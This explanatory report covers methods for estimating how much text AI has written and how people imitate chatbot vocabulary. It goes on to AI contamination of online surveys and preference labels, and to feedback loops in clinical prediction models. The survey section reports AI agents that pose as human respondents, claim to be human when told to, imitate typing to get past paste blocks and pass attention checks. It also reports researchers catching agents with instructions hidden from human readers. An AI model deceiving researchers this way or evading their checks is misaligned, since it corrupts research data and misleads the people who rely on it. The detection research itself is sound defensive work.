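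The old pages can't show how the detectors' error rates have changed since. Visokay and colleagues assumed that sensitivity and specificity could shift once, after the last snapshot of 2021, and then stayed constant. They treated small shifts as more likely than large ones. A typical shift would move a false-positive rate of 4.5% to between about 2.8% and 7.2%. They then tried other assumptions.

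| Assumption about errors after 2021 | Estimated share, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| One shift, as in the main result | 23.6% |
| One shift, with other model settings | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| No change | 27.7% |
| Specificity can keep changing (small pilot sample) | 9% to 22% |

The version with no change fitted the data much worse than the main one. A version in which the share of AI text stayed constant and only the detectors' errors changed fitted far worse still, so the growth in AI text is real. But in the pilot sample, the data could not distinguish a single shift in specificity from continuing change. More AI text and more false alarms on human text both increase the number of flagged pages, and the flags look the same in either case. The researchers therefore describe the level in August 2026 as conditional on their assumption that specificity changed only once.

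One reason for their assumption is that when specificity was allowed to keep changing, the model showed AI text declining late in the period, which is hard to believe while use of AI was growing. But if people gradually pick up chatbots' wording, specificity would not change in a single step at the start of 2022, nearly a year before ChatGPT came out. The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% does not include this uncertainty.

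Results from the second detector, Binoculars, raise another doubt. Binoculars works differently from Pangram's model, and the researchers ran it only on pages containing English. It flagged between 34% and 73% of the AI texts in the test collections, but only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that Pangram's model flagged. Visokay and colleagues conclude that Binoculars is much less sensitive to AI text on the web than in tests. But more of Pangram's flags on recent pages may be false than the study estimates. The commercial detector might have helped to settle this, but the researchers ran it only on the older pages and the test collections.

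Finally, there is no agreed definition of what detectors should find. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) compares definitions that range from anything a machine "produced, modified, or extended" to the coherent output of a language model. Pangram's open model flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI, while Binoculars flagged 34%. A web page that someone drafted and a chatbot tidied up may therefore count as AI text for one detector and human text for another.

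### Counting surplus words

Researchers can also estimate the amount of AI text without classifying individual documents. Chatbots overuse certain words, and some became much more common after 2022. According to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words of scientific English between 2020 and 2024, and "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19.

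The excess-vocabulary method compares a word's frequency with a projection from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) sets out the calculation for abstracts of biomedical papers. Let p be the share of abstracts that contain the word in a given year, p₋₂ the share two years earlier and p₋₃ the share three years earlier. The projected share is

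q = p₋₂ + 2 × max(p₋₂ − p₋₃, 0)

and the surplus is p − q. For 2024, the method takes the change from 2021 to 2022 and extends it for two more years, which keeps most of the period after ChatGPT's release out of the projection. If the word was becoming less common, the method assumes that it stayed at its 2022 level, which makes the surplus smaller. For example, if a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, the projection for 2024 is 1.3%. If 3.3% of abstracts contain it in 2024, the surplus is 2.0 percentage points.

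To turn a surplus into a share of AI text, researchers also need to know how often AI uses the word. Suppose it appears in 11.3% of abstracts that AI has edited. Then

share of AI text = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate) = (3.3 − 1.3) / (11.3 − 1.3) = 20%

This is the same as the detector correction, with the word acting as a crude detector that has a sensitivity of 11.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Researchers again can't observe the false-positive rate, because it depends on what people would have written in 2024 without AI. The method estimates it by assuming that human use of the word would have continued in a straight line.

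One way to test that assumption is to apply the method to years before ChatGPT, when there should be no surplus. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) did this for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Excluding one outlier, the largest surplus for any word of style, as opposed to subject matter, was 1.4 percentage points, and no such word appeared more than 1.2 times as often as projected. Surpluses smaller than these in later years could therefore be ordinary change. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) instead uses control words, which AI is not known to overuse. Their frequency barely changed in 2023, while abstracts containing two words from one group of AI markers became six times as common, though the baseline was only 122 papers.

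These checks show that the method seldom finds large surpluses in ordinary years, but they can't show that human writing would have followed its earlier trend after 2022 without AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of the main conference on human-computer interaction. The writing grew denser, with longer words, and it changed more between 2016 and 2026 than in other decades. Because the change began before anyone could have used a chatbot to write the papers, Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up an existing trend. If a trend was already accelerating, a straight line through two earlier years underestimates how much human writing would have changed, and the method counts the difference as an effect of AI.

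The results also depend on how researchers define a change. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compared features of preprint abstracts with projections based on pre-chatbot data and found a significant surplus in 174 of 304 comparisons. Often a word's frequency rose above its projection without a lasting change in its rate of growth. Some features of sentence structure began to grow faster but showed no clear surplus.

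A fixed list of words also goes out of date. At the conference that Kosch and colleagues studied, typical AI words became much more common around 2024 and then faded. Authors may have deleted words that had become notorious, or newer models may have used them less. Either way, anyone who counted only those words would have concluded that AI use was falling.

### AI's favourite words in human speech

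A writer who uses "delve" may have copied it from a chatbot's answer or picked up the habit from reading such answers. Spontaneous conversation is a good place to look for the habit alone, because speakers can't paste in text.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, collected 1.4 million podcast episodes. They used a classifier, about 90% accurate, to identify spontaneous speech from the audio, and kept 824,634 episodes. To find which words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they had it edit human-written texts and compared the results with the originals. "Delve" was at or near the top of the resulting list for early models.

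They then estimated how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had not come out. To do this for a word such as "delve", they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had followed the same path before the release. They chose these other words by pattern of use rather than meaning, because ChatGPT might also have affected words with similar meanings.

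In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (interval 22% to 63%). The increase was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education increase could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Use of the word rose only weakly, by 9%, in a general sample and fell slightly in sports podcasts.

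Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls and 8 became less common. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates, using only data from before ChatGPT, they found no such rise. A general drift in vocabulary is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI, and a new default model had replaced the one that favoured it. Chatbots can therefore make people avoid a word as well as adopt it. If writers also avoid "delve", it is less common in human text now than it was before 2022, and researchers who use the old rate will underestimate the share of AI text.

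An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots can influence which words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. The experiment shows that a chatbot's word choice can affect a person's a few minutes later, but it doesn't show that the habit lasts for months. Naming objects in pictures is also quite different from choosing verbs for a scientific paper.

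*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but is more cautious about the cause. Some of the words may have been catching on anyway, as "touch base" did in the 2000s, and models may have learned to overuse them because they were already spreading. The study couldn't test this because it had no counterfactual.

Both studies found much smaller increases in speech than researchers have found in writing. "Delves" became nearly 70 times as common in scientific English. If scientists had picked up the word only as much as podcasters did, its frequency would have risen from 0.21 to about 0.30 per million words, not to 14.38. Imitation probably explains at most a small part of that increase, even if scientists used chatbots more than podcasters did and people imitate more when they write than when they speak. It could explain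 a much larger share of the smaller increases that researchers find elsewhere.

### News writing in 34 languages

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found smaller increases of this kind in newspapers. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021 and had GPT-4.1-mini complete each one from its first half. Juzek then compared these endings with the originals to identify the words the model overused. In English, for example, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. The model overused verbs with similar meanings in 24 of the 34 languages.

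Juzek then checked how often the 20 most overused content words in each language appeared in real news. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1% between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while the frequency of comparison words, which the model and people had used equally often, fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with changes ranging from a rise of 88.9% in Romanian to a fall of 33.2% in Persian. In English, their frequency rose by 25.5%.

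The breadth of the pattern is hard to explain by chance, but Juzek avoids making a causal claim. The mix of news sites in the collection varies from year to year, and the data don't include which site each sentence came from. The average increase falls to 9.9% when calculated for the top 50 words instead of the top 20. In the ten languages with longer records, use of many of the words had already been rising slowly before 2022.

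Even if AI caused the whole increase, some journalists may have published text that a model wrote or edited, or many may have started to write "emphasize" themselves. The podcasts suggest that people's own word use can change by well over the average rise of 15%. In the abstracts, suppose that people who write without AI now use the marker word 2.3% of the time instead of the projected 1.3%. The same observations then give an estimated share of AI text of (3.3 − 2.3) / (11.3 − 2.3), or about 11%, instead of 20%.

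Counting more words doesn't solve the problem, because people don't seem to adopt words at random. Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT favoured most also tended to rise most in speech. Imitation therefore leaves a fainter version of the pattern that AI text leaves, and a small amount of AI text can look much like a large amount of imitation. Detectors have the same weakness. In the example with a detector that flags 25% of texts, if false alarms rose from 1% to 5% because people had started to sound like chatbots, the true share would be 23.5%, but a researcher still using the old rate would report 27.0%.

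### Whether there is one "AI language"

These methods also need a reliable picture of what AI text looks like. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, argue that each model has its own idiolect, the linguistic term for one person's habits of expression. They compared texts that six models wrote in 2024 with texts generated from the same prompts in 2026, mostly by newer models. Style differed between the two generations and among the models within each. In the 2026 group, contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 per million words in one model to more than 30,000 in another.

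Juzek's news study supports this. The ranking of words that GPT-4.1-mini overused in English correlated at 0.86 or above with the rankings for earlier GPT models and at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini. What many studies call AI language may therefore be mostly the language of ChatGPT. That was a reasonable stand-in while ChatGPT dominated the market, but it becomes less representative as people write with a wider range of models.

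Rudnicka and Juzek don't deny that models share habits, and the repeated overuse of words for "emphasize" across languages suggests that some habits are widespread. Their objection matters most for sensitivity. A detector's sensitivity to AI text varies by model, so its overall sensitivity depends on which models people are using in a given month. Visokay and colleagues had to use the output of models from around 2023 to estimate their main detector's sensitivity to AI text in other languages, which was only 36%. If the detector is worse at recognising text from newer models, the study underestimates the amount of AI text in those languages.

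### Text whose origin is known

To separate AI text from human imitation of it, researchers need evidence of how a text was produced, not only its wording. Unscripted speech can show imitation because the words must come from the speaker, but people don't speak the way they write. For writing, researchers can use keystroke logs, which record each key press and paste. Text that appears in one large block probably came from somewhere else, while false starts and corrections suggest that the writer probably composed it. The essay snapshots in the Middlebury trial were a less detailed record of the writing process. A log can be misleading if someone retypes an answer from a phone, so researchers also need to supervise the writers or record what they ask the AI.

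Some collections now document the origin of each text. AITDNA, one of the test sets that Visokay and colleagues used, contains 353 English texts by recruited authors, who wrote 95 of them without AI and 258 with it. It records what share of the words in each text came from a model. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use a chatbot, and saved each person's full conversation with it. Twelve of the 55 refused to have the chatbot generate any of their essay, so assignment to the AI group alone would not reliably show who wrote the text.

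Older texts can also show what AI does to a piece of writing. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays about self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021 and then revised after expert feedback. They gave three models the same first drafts and feedback. The students changed the meaning of their essays a little and in various directions, while the models changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. Since both sets of revisions started from the same drafts, neither the topic nor a general change in writing since 2021 can explain the difference.

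Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, used the same idea to interpret changes in 37,760 papers on language technology. They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers and found that its edits resembled some of the changes in papers published after ChatGPT's release. They take this to confirm that the new style comes from language models. The match makes an unrelated trend less likely, but it doesn't show how many authors used a model, because authors who had picked up its style would produce the same match. Miletić and Falk mention that researchers may adopt the style unconsciously.

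To estimate how much text AI has produced, researchers need new writing by people known to be working without AI. These writers may have picked up words from chatbots, which makes their work useful for showing how often today's human writing triggers a detector or contains a marker word. A sample from 2019 cannot show this. To measure AI's whole effect on language, researchers would still need the older sample and a projection from it, because the words people have picked up are part of that effect.

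New samples of human writing are easiest to collect for essays and other short pieces. Visokay and colleagues could learn little from paid volunteers writing under supervision about the false-positive rate on a French roofing contractor's website, where much of the text may come from a template. Volunteers who know the study is about AI may avoid words they associate with AI, which would make human writing look more distinct from AI text than it is outside the study.

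## Survey answers and labels that people produce with AI

Supervising volunteers is expensive, so researchers who need new answers from people often buy them through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where participants work unsupervised from home. Prolific had about 200,000 active users in 2024, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). Social scientists pay these people to take part in opinion surveys and psychology experiments, and AI developers pay them to label training data and judge models' output. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, mainly in language technology, about collecting written answers this way. Of the 100 who had done so, 58 had used the answers to evaluate models' output, 38 to train models and 33 to study opinions.

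### Pasting, editing and delegating

When a participant pastes a survey question into a chatbot and submits the reply, the survey records the chatbot's output instead of the participant's opinion. Participants who write an answer and ask a chatbot to tidy it still give mostly their own opinion, although models can change the meaning of a text even when told to edit it lightly. An agent, here a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser, can complete a whole survey with answers that reflect nobody's opinion, and one person can run many agents.

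In its experiments on AI use in surveys, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) counted pasting AI text and editing with AI together because researchers can't tell them apart. How much editing matters depends on what a study measures. A study of what people think about immigration loses little if a chatbot corrects their spelling, but in a study of how people express anger, editing may remove what the study set out to measure. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) discusses when AI use should count as part of how people now respond. For example, a company that wants to know what complaints to expect should probably let its test customers use chatbots, because its real customers will.

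### How many participants use chatbots

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin recruited 250 Americans for a survey about drones and privacy. The standard version took five minutes and paid $1.25. The researchers recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted text into every open-ended answer, or admitted using AI. One group couldn't paste, so the researchers had to judge it by other signs.

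| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Twice as long | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Participants asked not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Standard | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

Platform choice made by far the largest difference. But about 41% of participants in the standard MTurk survey had closely related internet addresses, so the 83.7% figure may partly reflect a few people using many accounts.

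None of the Prolific participants admitted using AI, not even the five the researchers suspected, although the survey promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. But in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI to help with open-ended survey questions. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues asked about people's habits. Most of those who reported some use said they used AI only sometimes, so the share using it in any one survey would be smaller. People may also find it easier to admit a habit than to admit using AI in the survey they are taking.

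Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 people, including 100 experienced researchers. Of these researchers, 44 had seen AI-written answers in their own data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of those with less experience had missed such answers. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The 44 most often relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Speed may be a poor sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's data, suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with about 6 for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance.

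### Agents and attention checks

Researchers have long screened out careless participants with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on a particular line. AI agents pass these checks easily. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a test survey and ran three open models on it, each small enough to run on a single desktop computer. The models passed the checks on both pages of questions in every completed run. The web page's code made this easier because it listed each question's type and permitted answers.

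In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tried harder to catch agents. They sent nine agents through a survey 40 times each, telling each to pose as a person of a given age and sex. No single check caught all nine. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems, caught two commercial agents every time, and a record of paste attempts caught two others every time. The remaining five, which used a free browser extension, always obeyed an instruction hidden from human readers. Together, the three checks caught all 360 runs, but nobody had tuned the agents to evade them. Paste attempts are also common among people. About 31% of participants in Xu and Malkin's main conditions copied or pasted something at least once, while Xu and Malkin suspected 23% of using AI.

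Rilla and colleagues had paid human participants £0.75 for the same survey. The agents using commercial services cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, and those running on the researchers' own computer cost only electricity, apart from the hardware. Most of the agents could therefore have been profitable if they had avoided detection.

Researchers disagree about how many AI agents are already taking surveys for money. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. A detector built by Prolific, which funded the study, flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that the flagged answers were poor, like those of older scripted bots, whereas AI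 agents that the team tested outperformed people on nearly all measures. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not released the detector to them.

Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform. Among people tested in person, 2.4% failed. If people online failed at the same rate and the tests caught every agent, agents made up about 4% of participants on the platform with the lowest failure rate and 40% on the one with the highest. But people at home may rush more than people in a laboratory, and if 6% of them failed, the platform with the lowest rate may have had no agents.

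Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than operating on a platform for months, where an agent needs a credible account history and must evade checks on devices and behaviour patterns. One author works for Prolific and another has advised it. Their argument explains why agents might be rare on closely managed platforms, but it is less reassuring about real account holders who pass the identity checks and then hand the surveys to an agent.

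### What contaminated answers do to results

Zhang and colleagues compared answers that people wrote in three studies before ChatGPT with a model's answers. The model's answers were more alike and more positive, especially when describing social groups. People used more emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A researcher who mistook the model's answers for human ones would underestimate prejudice.

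Answers from suspected AI users show a similar loss of variety. In Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected AI answers had an average similarity of 0.54 to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.35 for the other answers. The suspected users also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the other participants. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so these comparisons partly measure differences between the platforms. Some MTurk participants may also have clicked at random.

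Suppose two groups rate a policy from 0 to 10. Group A's true average is 7 and group B's is 4, a difference D of 3 points. If a fraction q of each group submits the same AI-typical answer, c, the measured difference is

[(1 − q) × 7 + q × c] − [(1 − q) × 4 + q × c] = (1 − q) × 3 = (1 − q)D

With q = 0.3 and c = 6, the averages become 6.7 and 4.6, and the difference falls to 2.1 points. Both averages move towards the AI answer of 6, which cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

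Answers within each group also vary less. A standard deviation of 2 in both groups would fall to about 1.7 in group A and 1.9 in group B. The narrower spread makes the remaining difference between the groups easier to detect, but researchers would still need about 1.7 times as many participants as with clean data. They would also underestimate how divided people are within each group.

Dividing the observed difference by 1 − q would restore the original one, as in a trial whose controls use AI, but researchers would have to know q. The formula also assumes that both groups use AI equally often. People who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to tell Zhang and colleagues that they used AI. If two groups both truly average 4, but 40% of one and 10% of the other submit the AI answer of 6, their averages become 4.8 and 4.2, a false difference of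 0.6 points.

Agents can also exaggerate differences between groups, because an agent posing as a particular kind of person may give that group's stereotypical answer. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI respondents given demographic profiles tend to exaggerate these differences. If AI produces a share q of each group's answers, and the groups differ by D points in human answers and G points in AI answers, the measured difference is (1 − q)D + qG. With D = 3, q = 0.3 and G = 5, it rises from 3 to 3.6 points. A mixture of pasted answers and agents could therefore shift the measured difference in either direction.

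### Preference labels and human scores

AI developers often show people two answers from a model, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more of what people prefer. If labellers ask a chatbot to choose, the developers train their model on the chatbot's preferences while believing they are human.

Developers often check quality by having two people label the same item and treating agreement as a sign of care. This can make labels made with AI look better than labels people make on their own. Suppose two people working without a chatbot agree 70% of the time, two who use the same chatbot always agree, and a person working without it agrees with a chatbot user 70% of the time. If 40% of labellers use the chatbot, 16% of pairs will consist of two chatbot users, and overall agreement will rise from 70% to about 75%. A developer who dismissed labellers for disagreeing too often would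 tend to remove those who don't use the chatbot.

Data contamination also distorts the human standard that developers score models against. Whether this raises or lowers a model's score depends on the type of score. If the score measures how often a model matches human labels, contamination inflates it. A model that matches unaided people 70% of the time would appear to match them 79% of the time if it had produced 30% of the labels itself.

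When people and models take the same test, people who secretly use a model inflate the human score. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman hid a term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. If one in five of the ordinary readers had secretly used a model with 88% accuracy, their unaided score would have been about 40%, and the models' lead over them would be larger than it appears.

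Researchers don't always remove AI-written answers when they find them. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues about such answers, 25 had excluded them, 12 had kept them with a warning label and 6 had included them without special treatment. Some had done more than one of these. Anyone who reuses data from those 6 could not tell which answers to distrust.

### Countermeasures and their costs

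**Asking people not to use AI** takes almost no effort. In Xu and Malkin's experiment, suspected use on Prolific fell from four people in 50 to none with the request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes an earlier study in which up to 24% of participants used AI despite such a request. The request worked better on some agents. When Xu and Malkin tested commercial agents in February 2026, Claude completed 17 of 30 standard surveys but refused all 30 that asked for no AI. Perplexity completed 21 of the standard surveys and 7 of those with the request, and Gemini refused every survey.

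**Asking about AI use afterwards, with no penalty for admitting it**, also gives results that depend on who is answering. About 39% of participants in the standard MTurk survey admitted using AI, but nobody on Prolific did. The commercial agents disclosed AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Rilla and colleagues told their nine agents to identify as human, and only one regularly disclosed AI use. A dishonest operator would probably give similar instructions.

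Disabling paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers, and 14% left no keystroke data, which suggests that they had tampered with the page. Xu and Malkin advise against the measure for now, though they think it might work better on other platforms. Disabling paste also doesn't stop agents that imitate typing, as Claude's did.

Keystroke records let people work normally, and researchers can examine them afterwards. But the records don't show whether a pasted answer came from a chatbot or from the participant's own draft in a word processor, and they miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's reply. Researchers also have to collect more personal data, which participants may object to.

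Any screening method will flag some honest people, and when few participants cheat, honest people can make up most of those flagged. *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps* describes visual questions that caught 97.1% of 526 agents, while traditional checks caught 2.3%. The questions also flagged 4.1% of participants whom the researchers assumed to be human. In a survey of 1,000 respondents that included 10 agents, the questions would flag nearly all the agents and about 41 humans, so about four out of five flagged respondents would be human. If the survey included 160 agents, about one in five would be.

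A worker falsely accused of using AI can lose future work as well as a payment. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%, so two rejections in 100 tasks would have excluded someone. They paid all participants, including those they suspected of using AI, which protects honest participants but removes a deterrent.

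Strict screening can also make a sample less representative. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three methods of screening out careless and dishonest respondents, whether or not they used AI, in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 Americans. Trap questions nearly eliminated the habit of agreeing with everything. Keeping only people whose details matched voter records increased error because it removed valid respondents. Removing suspected AI users carries a similar risk if they are concentrated in particular groups. Researchers can give more weight to the remaining members of those groups, but people who never use chatbots may hold different views from those who do.

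In-person collection allows supervision, but Andrew Gordon, lead author of the study of ten platforms, told Retraction Watch that returning to it entirely would be "extremely regressive" because such samples are typically less diverse. Collecting data in person can also change how people behave. Xu and Malkin ran a supervised pilot with 88 students and assigned some of them to use AI. They saw little of the browsing on other websites that was common among online participants.

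Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel by choosing households at random from address lists, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). People can't volunteer for the panel, so nobody can enrol invented respondents to collect the rewards. But a real member who answers online can still ask a chatbot what to write.

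## Predictions that change the outcomes used to check them

A hospital's records of patient outcomes can mislead researchers even if AI wrote none of them. Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the records no longer show what would have happened without the model. Developers use these same records to check the model and to train its next version.

### How the loop works

Suppose 1,000 patients share the same risk factors, and 30% of them would fall ill without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors give it to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%.

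The first version of the model, trained on records from before anyone used it, correctly predicts a risk of 30%. Doctors treat all 1,000 patients, and 150 fall ill instead of 300. A second version, trained on the new records, therefore predicts a risk of 15% for people with these risk factors. That is below the treatment threshold, so doctors stop treating the group and 300 people fall ill. A third version, trained on the records of those untreated patients, would predict 30% again.

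The second version's 15% is the correct risk for patients whose doctors act on the first version. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) write f(x) for the risk of a patient with characteristics x when doctors have no score, and g(x) for the risk when they have one. Doctors need f, which is 30% here, to decide whom to treat, but once the score is in use the records show only g, which is 15%. Retraining on such records as if they showed f is called naive updating.

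Hospitals could avoid this by never retraining, but models go out of date as patients and treatments change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* measured this effect for a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. It used the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over a simulated six years, the model's AUC averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months.

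Developers can't repair the records by leaving out treated patients alone. Doctors usually have reasons for not treating someone with a high score, so the high-scoring patients who remain are not typical. Adjusting for each treatment is also difficult, because even a complete file seldom shows how much the score influenced the doctor's decision.

When doctors prevent an illness that a model predicted, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records, so better treatment makes the model seem to overestimate risk more. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

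Hospitals can find it hard to tell such success from a real decline in a model's accuracy. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked a model that predicts readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In the last year of data, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the number predicted. Davis and colleagues note that either the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions or the model had become less accurate.

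### Self-fulfilling prophecies

If doctors withhold treatment from patients with poor predicted outcomes, they make the predictions come true. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that uses ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Because ECMO is demanding and risky, the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors therefore deny ECMO to such patients from 2020 to 2025, and more of them die. After retraining on data from those years, the model predicts a 0% chance.

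In the example with 1,000 patients, the model's mistake shows up in the next set of records, when untreated people fall ill. Here a mistake would never show up in the records. If ECMO improved so much that 30% of these patients would survive with it, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would receive it.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Developers normally judge a model, with settings θ, on data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. The model's expected error, or performative risk, is then

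PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the error on one case. The settings θ appear twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the outcomes. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it would produce itself.

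A stable model need not be optimal, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when nobody makes a prediction, and each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable prediction is 62.5%, because it raises the chance of heads to exactly 62.5%. The optimal prediction, which has the lowest average squared error, is 66.7%. This is too high, since it raises the chance of heads to only 63.3%, but its error is slightly lower than the stable prediction's (0.2333 against 0.2344) because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Neither prediction equals 60%, the rate without any prediction, so retraining until the model stops changing does not recover an AI-free baseline.

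Retraining doesn't always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes to the model cause only small changes in outcomes. A treatment threshold violates the last condition. Among the 1,000 patients, a prediction just above 20% leads to an illness rate of 15%, and one just below it leads to a rate of 30%. No prediction matches the rate it leads to, so retraining alternates indefinitely between predicting 15% and 30%.

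When doctors treat patients in proportion to their predicted risk, retraining may settle on a score that is a poor guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient with a 50% risk of heart disease if untreated and 10% if fully treated. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts milder treatment than the patient needs and leaves the risk at 30%. The score would then appear accurate in every later check. In some examples in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, meaning the highest expected loss on the data that results from its own deployment.

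Developers can check stability with the data a model has produced. Checking optimality is harder because, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out, it requires a comparison with the data that another model would have produced.

### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate, even if it is never retrained. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited from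 it.

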